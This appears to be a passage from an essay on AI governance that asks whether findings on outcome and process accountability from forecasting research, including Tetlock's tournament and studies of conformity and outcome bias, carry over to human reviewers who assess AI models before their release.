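The advantage of outcome accountability in the tournament probably depended on fast, frequent feedback. The researchers scored 135 questions in ten months. A reviewer who examined five AI models a year would need 27 years to receive as many results, even if every review produced a clear one. The decision-maker's choices would also affect many of those results.

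Some of what reviewers try to predict may be too uncertain for accountability to help. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Reviewers of AI models may face both kinds of task, since rare accidents are hard to predict and decisions about releasing models are increasingly political.

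*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a similar problem in intelligence work, where agencies are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats even if nobody could have predicted the event. An agency that has just missed an attack has good reason to exaggerate the next threat, whether or not this makes its forecasts more accurate.

Reviewers could still get some of the tournament's benefits by forecasting events whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, a reviewer might estimate the chance that a second team will find a new way around a developer's monitoring within a month. Such forecasts would test only part of the reviewer's work.

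The result about persuasion seems more likely to apply to reviewers, because they mainly produce explanations for others to use. This is a reason to judge reviewers at least partly on how well they explain their reasoning. The effect on executives might be smaller, though, because the forecasters who read the explanations wanted to be accurate and had no release date to meet.

Conformity is also likely to carry over, and may be worse outside the laboratory, because a reviewer who annoys a developer may lose access to its models, while a volunteer who annoys an experimenter loses very little. Judging the reviewer on process will not help if the developer decides what counts as a good process. Leaving that decision to the reviewer's own profession has a different risk. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes an experiment simulating an advertising meeting, warns that people who must justify themselves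 may favour the way of deciding that their colleagues prefer. Security specialists, for instance, might approve of a review that tested security thoroughly and almost nothing else.

Strict outcome accountability is harder to defend for reviewers, who depend on the developer's records, than for the tournament's forecasters, who could search the news for whatever they needed. If reviewers were judged only on accuracy, a careful one might refuse the work and leave it to someone less careful.

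The finding on escalation is too weak to rely on, even apart from these differences. The effect that failed to replicate is close to the one that would be useful here, which is process accountability stopping reviewers from defending their old conclusions against new evidence.

Forums may also find it hard to judge process without being influenced by the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including their outcomes. The students tended to think better of decisions with good outcomes, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. A forum could avoid much of this bias by assessing a reviewer's working papers soon after the report, before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm.
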